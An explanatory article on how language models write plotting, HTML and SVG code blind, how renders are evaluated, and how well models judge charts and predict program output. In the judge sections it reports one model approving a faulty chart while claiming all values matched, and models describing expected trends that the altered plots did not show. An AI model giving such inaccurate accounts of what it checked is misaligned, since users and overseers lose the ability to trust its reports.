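# Can language models produce correct plots, pages and drawings from their own code?

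## How code becomes a picture, and what the model does not see

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, including computer code. Some of that code draws something, such as a chart of monthly sales, a web page for a local club or a small picture of a house. The model writes a script or a markup file, and a second program, the *renderer*, turns it into a picture, the *render*. For charts, the renderer is often matplotlib, a Python plotting library. For web pages, it is a browser such as Chrome, which works from HTML (the page's content and structure) and CSS (its styling). For drawings in SVG, a format that describes shapes in words and numbers, it can be a browser or any other SVG viewer. Image generators are a different technology that produces pixels directly, with no code in between.

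When a model draws with code, the user can correct a label by hand or rerun the script on next month's figures, and the code sets each bar's height exactly from the data. The drawback is that the model writes code, while the user looks at the picture it produces.

### Writing before there is a picture

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text so far. The software around it picks one token, appends it, and the step repeats. Write *x* for the request and *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*_T) for the finished code. For each position *t* the model supplies

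p(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1}),

and only after the last token does the renderer R turn the whole program into the render R(*y*). The render appears nowhere among the conditions. Dong (2026), in *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback*, sets the problem up in much the same terms: the model has to commit to code before any render exists, and perfectly valid programs then produce legends that cover the data, text clipped at the edge of the frame and elements that run into each other. *Blind generation* means writing drawing code without seeing any render of it, whether or not anyone runs the code along the way.

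Layout is harder because the model writes the code in order. A plotting script usually sets the figure size in an early line and adds the labels further down. If a label does not fit, the model cannot go back and change the earlier line in a single pass. Many models reason in text before they answer, and they can use that text to plan a layout or even do calculations for it. This gives them more text to base the code on, but they still have no image of the result.

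### A plot, a page and a drawing

Suppose a script reads a file of measurements and plots them as a red line with a title. The code specifies the colour, the wording of the title, the thickness of the line and any coordinates that the model typed in. It usually does not specify the range of the axes, which then cannot be worked out without the file. Matplotlib finds the smallest box that holds the data and adds a margin of 5% on each side. In the worked example in Matplotlib's *Axis autoscaling*, x values from −6 to 6 give an axis from about −6.6 to 6.6. Matplotlib calculates the range only when the program asks for the limits or draws the figure. On a logarithmic axis, which cannot show zero or negative numbers, it replaces a lower bound of zero or less with the smallest positive value in the data.

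According to Matplotlib's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program must render a piece of text at least once before it can report how many pixels the text occupies. Matplotlib (2021) added a function in version 3.5.0 that performs these draw-time calculations without producing an image. Matplotlib also positions the legend at draw time by default, using the setting "best", which looks for the spot where the legend hides least. A stacking number attached to each element determines which elements lie on top. By default a line lies above a bar, even if the script adds the bar afterwards.

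A browser has more to work out before it can draw a page. It parses the HTML into a tree of elements and computes a style for each one from the page's CSS and its own default style sheet. Layout then gives every element a position and a size. Kosaka, in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*, compares a page before layout to a painting described over the phone, where a friend who hears of a big red circle and a small blue square still cannot reproduce the canvas. Font size and line breaks determine how tall a paragraph is, and its height determines where the next paragraph starts, so one word that wraps onto a new line can push down everything below it. After layout, the browser decides the order in which to paint the elements and then fills in the pixels. The painting order may differ from the order of the HTML if the CSS assigns stacking levels (the z-index property).

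The layout of a web page depends on the size of the window. Three cards, each 400 pixels wide, fit side by side on a laptop screen 1,440 pixels wide, but on a phone 390 pixels wide they wrap or run off the edge. A page therefore has a different render for each window size, and a screenshot records only one. Images can also change the layout as they load. MDN's *Populating the page*, an article from a reference site for web developers, gives an example in which the HTML names an image without its dimensions. The browser reserves a provisional space, then lays the page out again when the file arrives. If the file never arrives because the model made up its address, the page shows a gap or a line of substitute text.

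SVG leaves the least for the renderer to decide. A file for a house might give the coordinates of a rectangle with its top edge at y = 80 and a triangle for the roof. Shapes listed later cover earlier ones unless the file sets a different order. Nothing in the file specifies that the roof must touch the wall. SVG measures y downwards from the top, so a roof with its base at y = 70 floats ten units above a wall that starts at y = 80, and the file is still valid. Nested transformations require more arithmetic. If a group doubles the size of its contents and then shifts them 20 units to the right, a rectangle written at x = 40 ends up at x = 100. The width of a caption still depends on the font, and ordinary SVG text does not wrap, so a long caption can run past the edge of the drawing.

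Some facts missing from the code, such as the position of that rectangle or the 5% margin around data typed into the script, follow from the code and public rules, so a model could in principle work them out. Other missing facts depend on a data file, a window size or the fonts on a particular machine, and a model without access to those cannot work them out by reasoning.

Even the public rules change between releases. Announcing the first release candidate of Matplotlib 3.11.0 in April 2026, Elliott described a complete overhaul of text and font processing and could not guarantee that text would be bit-for-bit identical to earlier releases. Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.11.0* lists corrections to how images are drawn, some of which shift the output by up to a pixel. These changes are too small to spoil a chart, but the same code can produce different pixels on two computers with different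 versions of Matplotlib.

### Twelve months on one axis

A bar chart with one bar per month shows how an ordinary request goes wrong with no mistake in the code. The script needs three lines once matplotlib is loaded and `sales` holds twelve numbers:

```python
months = ["January", "February", "March", "April", "May", "June", "July",
          "August", "September", "October", "November", "December"]
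plt.bar(months, sales)
plt.savefig("sales.png")
```

Matplotlib's default settings determine everything else. A figure is 6.4 inches wide at 100 dots per inch, or 640 pixels. The axes take up 77.5% of that width, from 0.125 to 0.9, which leaves 496 pixels for the bars.

The twelve bars and their margins must fit in those 496 pixels. Matplotlib places text categories at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and centres a bar 0.8 units wide on each one. Twelve bars therefore run from −0.4 to 11.4, a span of 11.8 units. A 5% margin on each side increases the span to 12.98 units. The centres of neighbouring labels are therefore 496 / 12.98, or about 38 pixels, apart.

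The tick labels are in 10-point type. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so at 100 dots per inch the type size is 13.9 pixels. The default font is DejaVu Sans, a fairly wide face, and a letter in it takes up very roughly 0.6 of the type size. The exact widths are in the font file. "September" has nine letters:

9 × 0.6 × 13.9 ≈ 75 pixels.

The word "September" is about twice as wide as its slot. Matplotlib centres it under its bar, so it extends about 37 pixels to either side, almost exactly to the midpoints of "August" and "October", and overprints about half of each. January and February also overlap, as do all the months from August to December. Only the short names from April to July are comfortably clear of each other.

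The result hardly depends on the rough estimate of letter width. For "September" and "October" not to overlap, the average letter would have to be narrower than 0.35 of the type size, which is narrower than a "t" in this font. Widening the axes to fill all 640 pixels would not fix the overlap either, because each label would still have only 49 pixels. At the default proportions, the figure would have to be about 11 inches wide before the longest neighbouring labels stopped overlapping. Three-letter abbreviations would fit easily, at about 25 pixels each, and a program can also measure the drawn labels and rotate them if they overlap. The three lines above neither abbreviate the names nor check for overlap, and matplotlib does neither by default. Matplotlib's *Fixing too many ticks* confirms that text categories get one tick each, however many there are, and shows a hundred of them crowded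 into an unreadable strip.

### Code that runs and a picture that is right

The script for the twelve months finishes without an error and writes a valid image file. It therefore counts as a success by the simplest measure, the *execution pass rate*, which is the share of generated programs that run and produce a render. *Visual fidelity* is how closely the render matches the requested content or a reference image, by some stated measure. Only programs that run have a render to compare, and that render may look nothing like what was requested.

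Renderers are designed to tolerate mistakes, which makes it easier for code to run and still produce the wrong picture. A browser never rejects HTML. If the tags close in the wrong order, it repairs the structure according to fixed rules, as Kosaka notes. (Browsers are stricter with an SVG file opened by itself, where an unclosed tag usually produces an error.) Matplotlib accepts numbers and dates stored as text, a common accident when a program reads a spreadsheet file, and spaces them evenly in the order they come. In one example from its documentation, the dates run from October to December 2021 and then to September of the same year. The code doesn't crash, but a reader who glances at the shape of the line could draw a false conclusion. That is arguably worse than overlapping month labels, which are at least easy to notice.

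In the extreme case, the picture can be blank even though the figure contains many elements, because they are all transparent or outside the visible area. Matplotlib's developers considered adding a built-in test for empty figures but decided against it. They say the only reliable check is to render the figure and inspect the result.

### What can come back to the model

After the code runs, the model can receive two kinds of feedback. *Execution feedback* is the text that running the code returns, such as output, error messages and measurements. *Render feedback* is the rendered image, or a description of it, which the model can use to revise the code. The twelve-month chart produced no error message, even though its labels collide. The script could reveal the collision in text by printing the label positions, but only if someone had thought to measure them. The image shows the labels running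 together under the axis.

A *text-only model* takes in only text, so it can use execution feedback directly but render feedback only as a description. A *vision-language model* also takes in images. Dong's training method works with both. It gives a vision-language model a screenshot of what its code produced. For a text-only model, a separate program converts the render into a table of scores for faults such as overlap and poor contrast. If the code crashes and there is no render, the error message replaces the screenshot.

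A model that can take in images may still never see its own work. A vision-language model that receives a screenshot of a web page and writes HTML to reproduce it has seen the target but not its own page, so it is still generating blind in the sense used here. It sees its own page only if someone runs the renderer and passes the result back. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (Sansford, Law and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that nobody can reliably assess visual output before the code is run and rendered, and it automates the rendering and feedback. One model writes the page, an automated browser renders it, and a vision-language model that sees the request and the render, but not the code, lists the problems. The code-writing model is then called twice more, first to turn those problems into specific code changes and then to make the changes.

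A *coding agent* can arrange much of this by itself. It is a language model that can write files, run commands and act on the results over many turns. It can see the picture only if its tools and underlying model support images. An agent built on a text-only model can save `sales.png`, confirm that the file exists and report the job done without seeing the image.

The month labels raise three separate questions: whether a model can predict from the code that "September" will not fit, whether the rendered chart is correct, and whether the model can fix a faulty chart once the code has run. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. A model may rotate the labels because many scripts in its training data do so, and get a clean chart without estimating their widths. Another may correctly calculate whether the labels fit when a user asks, but never do so while writing a chart. A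 third may write overlapping labels every time and fix them as soon as it gets the screenshot. That third model may be good enough for someone who only needs the chart, provided that some step in the process shows it the picture.

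## How to decide whether a plot or page is correct

The code for the twelve-month bar chart ran without an error but produced unreadable labels, so whether the chart counts as correct depends on the test. The weakest test checks only whether the code ran. Stricter ones check whether the requested parts are present, whether the render matches a reference image, whether the data are right, and whether a person looking at the picture finds anything wrong. This ranking is rough because each test misses faults that another catches. For example, a data check can pass a chart with illegible labels, and an image comparison can rate a chart as nearly perfect when one bar is wrong.

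### Whether the code runs and the parts are there

The execution pass rate can be high even when most of the pictures are wrong. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 200 first attempts by four leading models of late 2025 at turning existing charts into code. Of the 200 programs, 186 (93%) rendered, but only 27 of those renders were correct. Most of the other 159 had at least two kinds of fault, and the most common kind was wrong or missing data.

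A checklist turns the request into yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share answered yes. For the sales chart, the questions might be whether it has twelve bars, the requested title and a unit on the vertical axis. A program can answer many such questions from the file. Kim, Jung and Choo (2026), in *EditPPT*, did this for 183 requests to edit slide decks, such as changing the font of all body text. They marked every shape on the affected slides as one that must change, may change or must stay the same, and compared the files before and after with 69 types of check. Rules alone were enough for 157 of the requests. The other 26 also needed a language model, for instance to decide whether a translation was faithful. Listing what must stay the same is useful for charts and pages too, since a model that recolours a title may also move it.

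A checklist misses errors that its questions don't cover. The sales chart can pass all three questions above even if its month names overlap. Wu and colleagues describe a case where the instruction was to move a chart's legend to the top left corner. Gemini-3-Pro accepted the result because the legend was in that corner, even though it covered a bar and some labels.

### Comparing the render with a reference

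Someone who copies a page from a design, or redraws a published chart, has a reference image, and a program can compute how close the render comes to it. The simplest measure is pixel error. If *x*_i and *y*_i are the brightness of pixel *i* in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error over *N* pixels is

MSE = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*_i − *y*_i)².

Papers usually convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match.

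Pixel error penalizes small shifts so heavily that a blank image can score better than a perfect copy that is slightly out of position. Suppose a black line chart on a white background has ink on 3% of its pixels. A blank white image differs from it in those pixels, so its MSE is 0.03 and its PSNR is 15.2 decibels. A perfect copy shifted just far enough that its ink doesn't overlap the original's differs in 6% of the pixels, which lowers its PSNR to 12.2 decibels.

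The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a pair of windows with mean brightness μ_x and μ_y, variances σ_x² and σ_y², and covariance σ_xy,

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. The average over all windows is the score for the image, and identical images score 1. According to *ChatVis* (2025), which presents a system that writes code for scientific visualisations, structural similarity often agrees with human intuition better than pixel error does. Charts and pages are mostly background, however, and a window that is plain white in both images scores exactly 1. If 85% of the windows are blank in both and all the others score 0, the average is still 0.85. A missing label or a wrong digit barely changes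 it.

Other measures can detect some errors that PSNR and SSIM miss. LPIPS compares how a neural network trained on images responds to each picture, and ΔE measures colour difference on a scale designed to match human perception. *From Pixel to Coding* (2026) compared them with PSNR and SSIM on figures that models had redrawn in Python, MATLAB, R and LaTeX. The measures mostly agreed, but for R figures the rank correlation between colour difference and PSNR was only −0.34. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a closer match should have a lower colour difference and a higher PSNR. PSNR can miss slightly wrong colours. Neither ΔE nor LPIPS checks whether the numbers on the axis are right.

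CLIP similarity does not compare pixels directly. CLIP is a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information* (2025) defines the score as the cosine of the angle between the embeddings **u** and **v** of the two screenshots:

CLIP similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|).

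Small shifts hardly affect the CLIP score, but many real faults hardly affect it either. A common version of CLIP shrinks the image to 224 pixels a side, which leaves the body text of a desktop page only a few pixels high. *DOne* (2026) had 20 developers and designers compare copies of 50 real web pages. Copies from an earlier system, DC-Gen, had a reasonable CLIP score but very low human ratings, because people heavily penalised broken details that hardly affected the score.

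A program can also compare the two pages block by block. *ComUICoder* (2026) does this with measures from an earlier benchmark, Design2Code, which detect the visual blocks on both pages and pair them up. One score is the share of the blocks' area that was matched. Three more compare the text, colour and position of each pair. The text score is 2*m* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two texts and *m* is the number of characters they share. "Sept" in place of "September" gets 2 × 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.62. If the program counts only shared characters and ignores their order, "£2,150" in place of "£1,250" gets 1, the full score. Position scores can be high even when two blocks overlap, because each block can still be close to the right place.

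Across many pages, automatic scores follow human opinion fairly well. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), which tests copies of animated web pages, compared eight measures with 400 human preferences and found rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For long pages, *LongWebBench* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.83 between its automatic scores and human scores, but only 0.60 for visual style. These results support using the measures to rank systems, but they are weaker evidence about a single picture. Wu and colleagues show obviously flawed charts that get high PSNR, SSIM and CLIP scores.

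To judge whether a plot or page is correct, rather than only rank it against others, an evaluator must also choose a cut-off score. *UI2Code^N* (2025) has a model score the similarity of two screenshots from 0 to 100 and counts a page as accurate if it scores above 80. A page that scores 81 therefore passes even if it lost the other 19 points for a broken checkout button.

### Right data and no visible fault

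When a chart comes from a data file, a program can compare the two. If the file holds values *d*_i and the chart shows values *v*_i, the largest difference |*v*_i − *d*_i| should be zero, apart from rounding. In matplotlib, a script can read bar heights back from the figure before saving it. Comparing them with the file finds a dropped row or a wrong column, which a reader could hardly notice by looking.

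Checking only the stored heights misses faults in how the chart displays them. For example, Wu and colleagues deliberately gave some charts an axis that stops just below the highest value. If the tallest bar is 100 and the axis ends at 90, the figure still stores a height of 100, but the reader sees a bar cut off at 90. The check must therefore also cover the axis range, the labels and the legend.

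The strictest test is for a careful person to look at the render and find nothing wrong. This can catch faults that nobody listed in advance, but people disagree and get tired. In *Vision2Code* (2026), four people rated the same 180 pictures that models had reproduced in code. The reliability of a single rater was 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the four raters' average was 0.92. In Wu and colleagues' study, ten computer science students agreed with the expert labels on 96% of chart reproductions, but on only 65% of the pairs that differed in visual style and 67% of those that differed in colour. Wu and colleagues blame fatigue and lack of expertise. Style is also partly a matter of taste, so some of the disagreement may not be error.

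Hiring four people to rate every chart is rarely practical. *Vision2Code* also compared automatic measures with its human ratings. The best was a *model judge*, a vision-language model that scores the render using written criteria for each type of image. It agreed with the human average more closely than SSIM, PSNR or CLIP did. It is harder to say whether such a judge can find the faults on a particular page.

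### Model judges on pages: ScreenProof

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenProof*, tested whether judges can find what is wrong with a phone screen from a screenshot, with no design to compare it with. They planted faults in HTML pages by changing the code, so they could record exactly which element was wrong and where it appeared. For example, a title might run off the screen, one button might have sharp corners among round ones, or a switch might come from another phone maker's design. Their main test has 2,158 screenshots with one fault each and 607 clean ones (120 real screens and 487 generated pages).

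The judge must draw a box around each fault. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Precision *P* is the fraction of the judge's boxes that are correct, and recall *R* is the fraction of faults it finds. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a judge scores low if it draws boxes everywhere or never reports a fault.

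| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Elements unlike the rest of the page found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 0.22 |
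| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 0.48 |

The five frontier judges flagged between 18% and 62% of the clean real screens and between 18% and 82% of the clean generated pages. Of the five, Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults and raised the most false alarms. ProofJudge, a small open model, had the best F1 score, 0.48. Sun and colleagues trained it on pages with planted faults and set it to report only findings it was confident in.

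Some of the false alarms could be real faults that the labels missed. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 wrong labels, but leaving those items out changed no F1 score by more than 0.01. There is more reason to be cautious about ProofJudge's lead, because it was trained on the same kind of planted fault that the test contains. OwlEye is an outside set of 600 Android screenshots, half of which have display problems. Gemini 4 Argon came first on it with an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for ProofJudge. Scores are higher on OwlEye than on the planted-fault test partly because the judge only has to detect a problem, not locate it.

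How well a model detects faults depends heavily on the type of fault. In a separate test of text layout, Gemini 4 Argon found 86% of the words broken in the middle but only 17% of the labels whose letters touched. It also flagged 56% of pages on which the spacing of all similar elements had been changed equally, though none was out of place. Sun and colleagues then tried the judges' findings as repair instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 95% of 85 style faults when given the page's code and screenshot without a hint, but it also altered 12% of clean pages. When it was given Gemini 4 Argon's findings and told to change nothing else, it repaired only 55%, because it left the real fault alone when a finding named the wrong element.

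### How many alarms are true

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pages are faulty. In the OwlEye results, for example, half the screens were faulty. Gemini 4 Argon flagged 28% of the normal screens, so it was right on 72% of them. Since it was right on 84% of all screens, it must have flagged about 96% of the faulty ones.

Suppose a judge with these rates checks 100 pages, of which 20 are faulty. It flags 0.96 × 20, or about 19, of the faulty pages. It also flags 0.28 × 80, or about 22, of the clean ones. Of its 41 or 42 alarms, only 46% are true. In general, if a share π of the pages is faulty, the judge's hit rate is *h* and its false alarm rate is *f*, the share of true alarms is

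π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*).

If only 5 of the hundred pages were faulty, 15% of the same judge's alarms would be correct. The judge is more reliable when it passes a page. In the first case it passes about 58 pages, so a person could inspect only the other 42 and miss, on average, fewer than one faulty page.

That saving depends on the high hit rate, which came from fairly visible problems such as overlapping or missing text. Suppose instead that the judge finds 38% of faulty pages and flags 18% of clean ones, Gemini 4 Argon's figures for general faults and clean pages in the main ScreenProof test. It would then raise about 8 true alarms and 14 false ones, and 12 faulty pages would go through. (The 38% counts only faults that the judge also located correctly, so its hit rate for whole pages may be higher.)

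### Model judges on charts: ChartJudgeBench

Wu and colleagues tested 26 models as judges of charts drawn by code. In the first part, each judge picked the better of two versions of a chart. To make the pairs, Gemini-3-Pro added one fault at a time to the code of 809 charts, and five experts kept the 1,003 pairs with a single clear fault. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored a point only if it chose the better chart both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first image would score zero.

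Gemini-3-Pro scored 95.0%, GPT-5.2 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.6%. The average over all 26 models was 35.3%. DeepSeek-VL chose the first image in 99.9% of cases and scored 0.2%. Gemini-3-Pro's score may be somewhat inflated because the same model wrote the faults. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Judges with higher scores also gave more useful feedback when Wu and colleagues tried five of them in a loop that revised 100 charts. Feedback from Gemini-3-Pro raised the charts' scores by 7.3 points on average, while feedback from LLaVA-Critic-R1, which had scored 7.8% on the pairs, lowered them by 1.4 points.

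In the second part, the judge must accept or reject a reproduction of a chart (315 cases) or an edited chart (335 cases), with good and faulty results in nearly equal numbers. Even the strongest judges were much less reliable on this part. On reproductions, Gemini-3-Pro was right in 75.6% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 74.3%. Gemini-3-Pro accepted 42% of the faulty charts and rejected only 6% of the good ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 16% of the faulty charts and rejected 35% of the good ones. Many of the open models accepted nearly everything. One proprietary judge, Seed1.6-VL, approved a chart and reported that all values matched, although one line had six data points instead of five.

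Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped the stronger judges reject faulty chart edits. Gemini-3-Pro rejected 84% of them, up from 64%, and GPT-5.2 rejected 83%, up from 70%. These figures cover only faulty edits, so the examples may also have made the judges reject more good ones. Taking a majority vote over several runs produced smaller and less consistent gains.

Judges therefore err in opposite directions in the two benchmarks. They report too many faults when asked to list those on a screen with no reference, but most of them pass too many faulty charts when asked whether a chart is acceptable. The wording of the task may be part of the reason, though the models and pictures also differ. Anyone who wants to rely on a judge should measure its error rates on a few dozen of their own pages or charts, including some known to be clean. This is especially important when developers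 use judges' verdicts as rewards in training.

### Plots that contradict expectation: bluffbench

A model can also misread a plot because of its prior expectations about the data. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes bluffbench, a test from the data-analysis software company Posit. Couch and Altman secretly altered well-known datasets, then asked models to plot the data and describe the result. In a dataset of cars, they reversed the horsepower figures so that fuel efficiency rose with horsepower in the plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that fuel efficiency fell as horsepower rose. The models did better on invented data whose column names only suggested a pattern, such as hours of study and exam scores, but they still missed the real pattern in a large share of cases.

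In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) found that models could read the plots well when the test was repeated with neutral names such as x and y. GPT-5.2 described every plot correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. They also had a second copy of the model, without access to the conversation, describe the altered plots while ignoring the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually questioned or ignored them. Prompting the model to write down the visual pattern before interpreting it raised accuracy to 92% on the invented data but did not help with the famous datasets.

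Newer models have overcome much of this problem. In June, Posit (2026) reported that the best score on the altered famous datasets had risen from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for Claude Fable 5. A month later, Posit (2026) described a harder version, bluffbench2, in which the model works through an ordinary analysis session and one plot contains a subtle sign of bad data, such as a stuck sensor or a few points that someone filled in along a straight line. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the top score of 16%. When Posit made the same oddities slightly easier to see, models reported them consistently, which suggests that they miss the subtler ones mostly because they have trouble seeing them. Models sometimes added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the problem.

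A model that doesn't comment on a plot may not have checked it, and the same is true of figures in longer documents. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to review 31 complete scientific papers, each with a figure or table that contradicted the text. The reviews mentioned that figure or table 60.6% of the time but identified the contradiction in only 3.3% of cases. In a separate run, naming the figure in the prompt, without saying that anything was wrong with it, raised the identification rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. The grading was lenient, so the true rates are probably lower, but the comparison suggests that it helps to tell a judge which figure to check.

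### Choosing a test

The first check on a chart in a report should be against its data. A script can compare the plotted values and their labels with the data file and confirm that the axis includes every value. Someone should then look at the chart at its final size, because labels that are clear on a large screen may overlap or become too small to read in print. A model judge can do a first visual check if it gets the caption and direct questions, such as whether any labels overlap or whether the legend covers a line. Someone who knows the data well enough to notice a wrong number should do the final check.

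The best automatic test for a page copied from a design is to take a screenshot at the same window size and compare the text, position and colour of each block with the design. Prices, names and dates need an exact comparison, since a similarity score can stay high even when digits are swapped. A single SSIM or CLIP score is good enough to choose between drafts that differ a lot, but too coarse to approve the final page. A person should compare the two images side by side, and also open the page at phone width if the design covers only the desktop.

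A free drawing, such as a house in SVG, has no data or reference to check it against. A short checklist can still cover what the request requires: the house has a door, the door is inside the wall, and the roof touches the wall. For simple shapes, the last two can be checked from the coordinates. The user has to decide whether the drawing looks like the house they had in mind. If there are several drafts, a model judge can help choose between them, provided it sees each pair in both orders and prefers the same drawing both times.

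## Predicting what a program outputs without running it

A model that writes a chart without running the code has to predict what the code will do. Text output is the simplest case to study, because an evaluator can check whether the predicted text exactly matches the real text, without similarity scores or judges. It also matters for charts, because a plotting script often calculates its values before drawing them, and an error in a total makes the bar the wrong size.

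### A function traced by hand

This Python function adds up a list of numbers and takes off ten whenever the running total goes above ten:

```python
def f(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total = total + v
        if total > 10:
            total = total - 10
    return total
```

For the call `f([4, 9, 7])`, the loop makes three passes:

| Pass | `v` | `total` after adding | Above 10? | `total` at the end of the pass |
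|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | no | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | yes | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | no | 10 |

The function returns 10 because the code subtracts only when the total is above 10, and on the last pass the total is exactly 10. Adding the three numbers to get 20 and then subtracting tens until nothing is left gives the wrong answer, 0.

A model can answer such a question in three ways. It can state the output at once, but then the network has to do all the arithmetic before the first token of the answer. It can reason in words first, and skip or summarise the steps that look routine. Or it can write out the *execution trace*, the step-by-step record of the program's variables as the program runs. Here the trace has 13 steps, one for each line Python executes, including the loop line each time Python returns to it. Reasoning and traces both put the intermediate totals into the text, where the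 model can use them for the next step.

### CRUXEval, the standard test

Gu, Rozière and colleagues introduced the standard test of this ability, CRUXEval, in 2024. It consists of 800 generated Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. One task gives the input and asks for the output, and the other gives the output and asks for an input that would produce it. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reprints the output prompt in full. The prompt ends with an unfinished line such as `assert f([4, 9, 7]) == ??`, and the model gets credit only if it fills in the exact value.

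By the end of 2025, leading models were scoring close to the maximum on the test. Spiess and colleagues measured 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and between 12% and 67% for small open models. The 99% is weaker evidence that a model can predict outputs than it would be on unpublished functions, because the model may have seen the published ones, or many like them, in training. Spiess and colleagues therefore made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions by slightly altering the original inputs, and ran the functions to get the true outputs.

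Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% on the new inputs, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80%, and it got every input right for only 56% of the functions. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% on the original inputs when the researchers renamed variables or rewrote the code in an equivalent form, such as by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Yet GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 97% on the new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suspect that compressing the smaller model made it more robust. But all the models ran at their default settings, so a simpler explanation could be that some reasoned more than others before answering.

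### When the code raises an exception

Some of the altered inputs made the functions raise an *exception*, an error that stops the program unless the code handles it. The function above raises one for `f([4, "9", 7])` because Python cannot add a number to a piece of text. GPT-5.2 was right on about 81% of the original and altered inputs that ran normally, but on only about 15% of those that raised an exception. In the other 85%, its answer mentioned no exception. Mismatched types, as in the example with "9", were among the hardest exceptions to predict. GPT-5.2 recognised 5% of them and Gemini 3 Pro 28%.

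Much of this drop came from the prompt. CRUXEval's original prompt tells models to give a value and doesn't mention exceptions. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction about exceptions and one example, GPT-5.2 rose from 15% to 81% and Gemini 3 Pro from 49% to 98%. The models could trace most of these cases, but they answered as if the function had to return something. However, with a prompt that drew attention to both exceptions and types, GPT-5.2's accuracy on normal inputs fell from 81% to 76%, largely because it predicted failures that did not happen. To find out whether a script will crash, it is better to ask that directly, since a question about what it prints invites a plausible value.

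### Meta's Code World Model

Most of the code in a model's training data shows what programs look like, with no record of what happens when they run. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team added that record on a large scale. *CWM* (2025) describes the result, Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and is free to download for research. The team collected more than 120 million Python functions, generated inputs for them automatically and saved the local variables after each line. In the training text, the source code comes first, followed by an alternation between the state of the variables and the line that Python runs next. The second pass through the loop above would look roughly like this, with dots for any value that has not changed since the previous step:

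```
values: ...   total: ...   v: 9      next line: total = total + v
values: ...   total: 13    v: ...    next line: if total > 10:
values: ...   total: ...   v: ...    next line: total = total - 10
values: ...   total: 3     v: ...    next line: for v in values:
```

The team also traced programming contest solutions and the test suites of real software projects. A second model then rewrote about 75 million of the function traces in ordinary English, which is closer to the way models reason.

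To isolate the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding the Python traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output task, which tests predicting what short functions return, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in large projects, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

The full-size model got 66.6% of the CRUXEval functions right when it stated the output at once. With a full trace it got about 88% right, using 497 tokens on average, and with reasoning in words it got 94.0% right, using 1,164 tokens. Reasoning in words led to about half as many errors as tracing but took more than twice as many tokens.

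Before the last stage of training, the model did better with traces (87.3%) than with reasoning (83.3%). That last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct solutions to coding and mathematics problems. It gave the model a lot of practice at reasoning in words and hardly changed its results with traces. Reasoning's final lead may therefore reflect the training more than any advantage of words over traces.

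### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a trace right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that all *n* steps are right is

P = *p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 500, this gives 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, so with an error rate of one step in a thousand, about 39% of traces contain an error. After 693 steps, the chance of an error-free trace falls to one half. At 99% accuracy per step, fewer than one trace in a hundred would reach 500 steps without a mistake. To trace 500 steps correctly 95% of the time, the model would need about 99.99% accuracy per step. A program can easily run for 500 steps. The function above executes three or four lines for each number, so a list of 150 numbers is enough.

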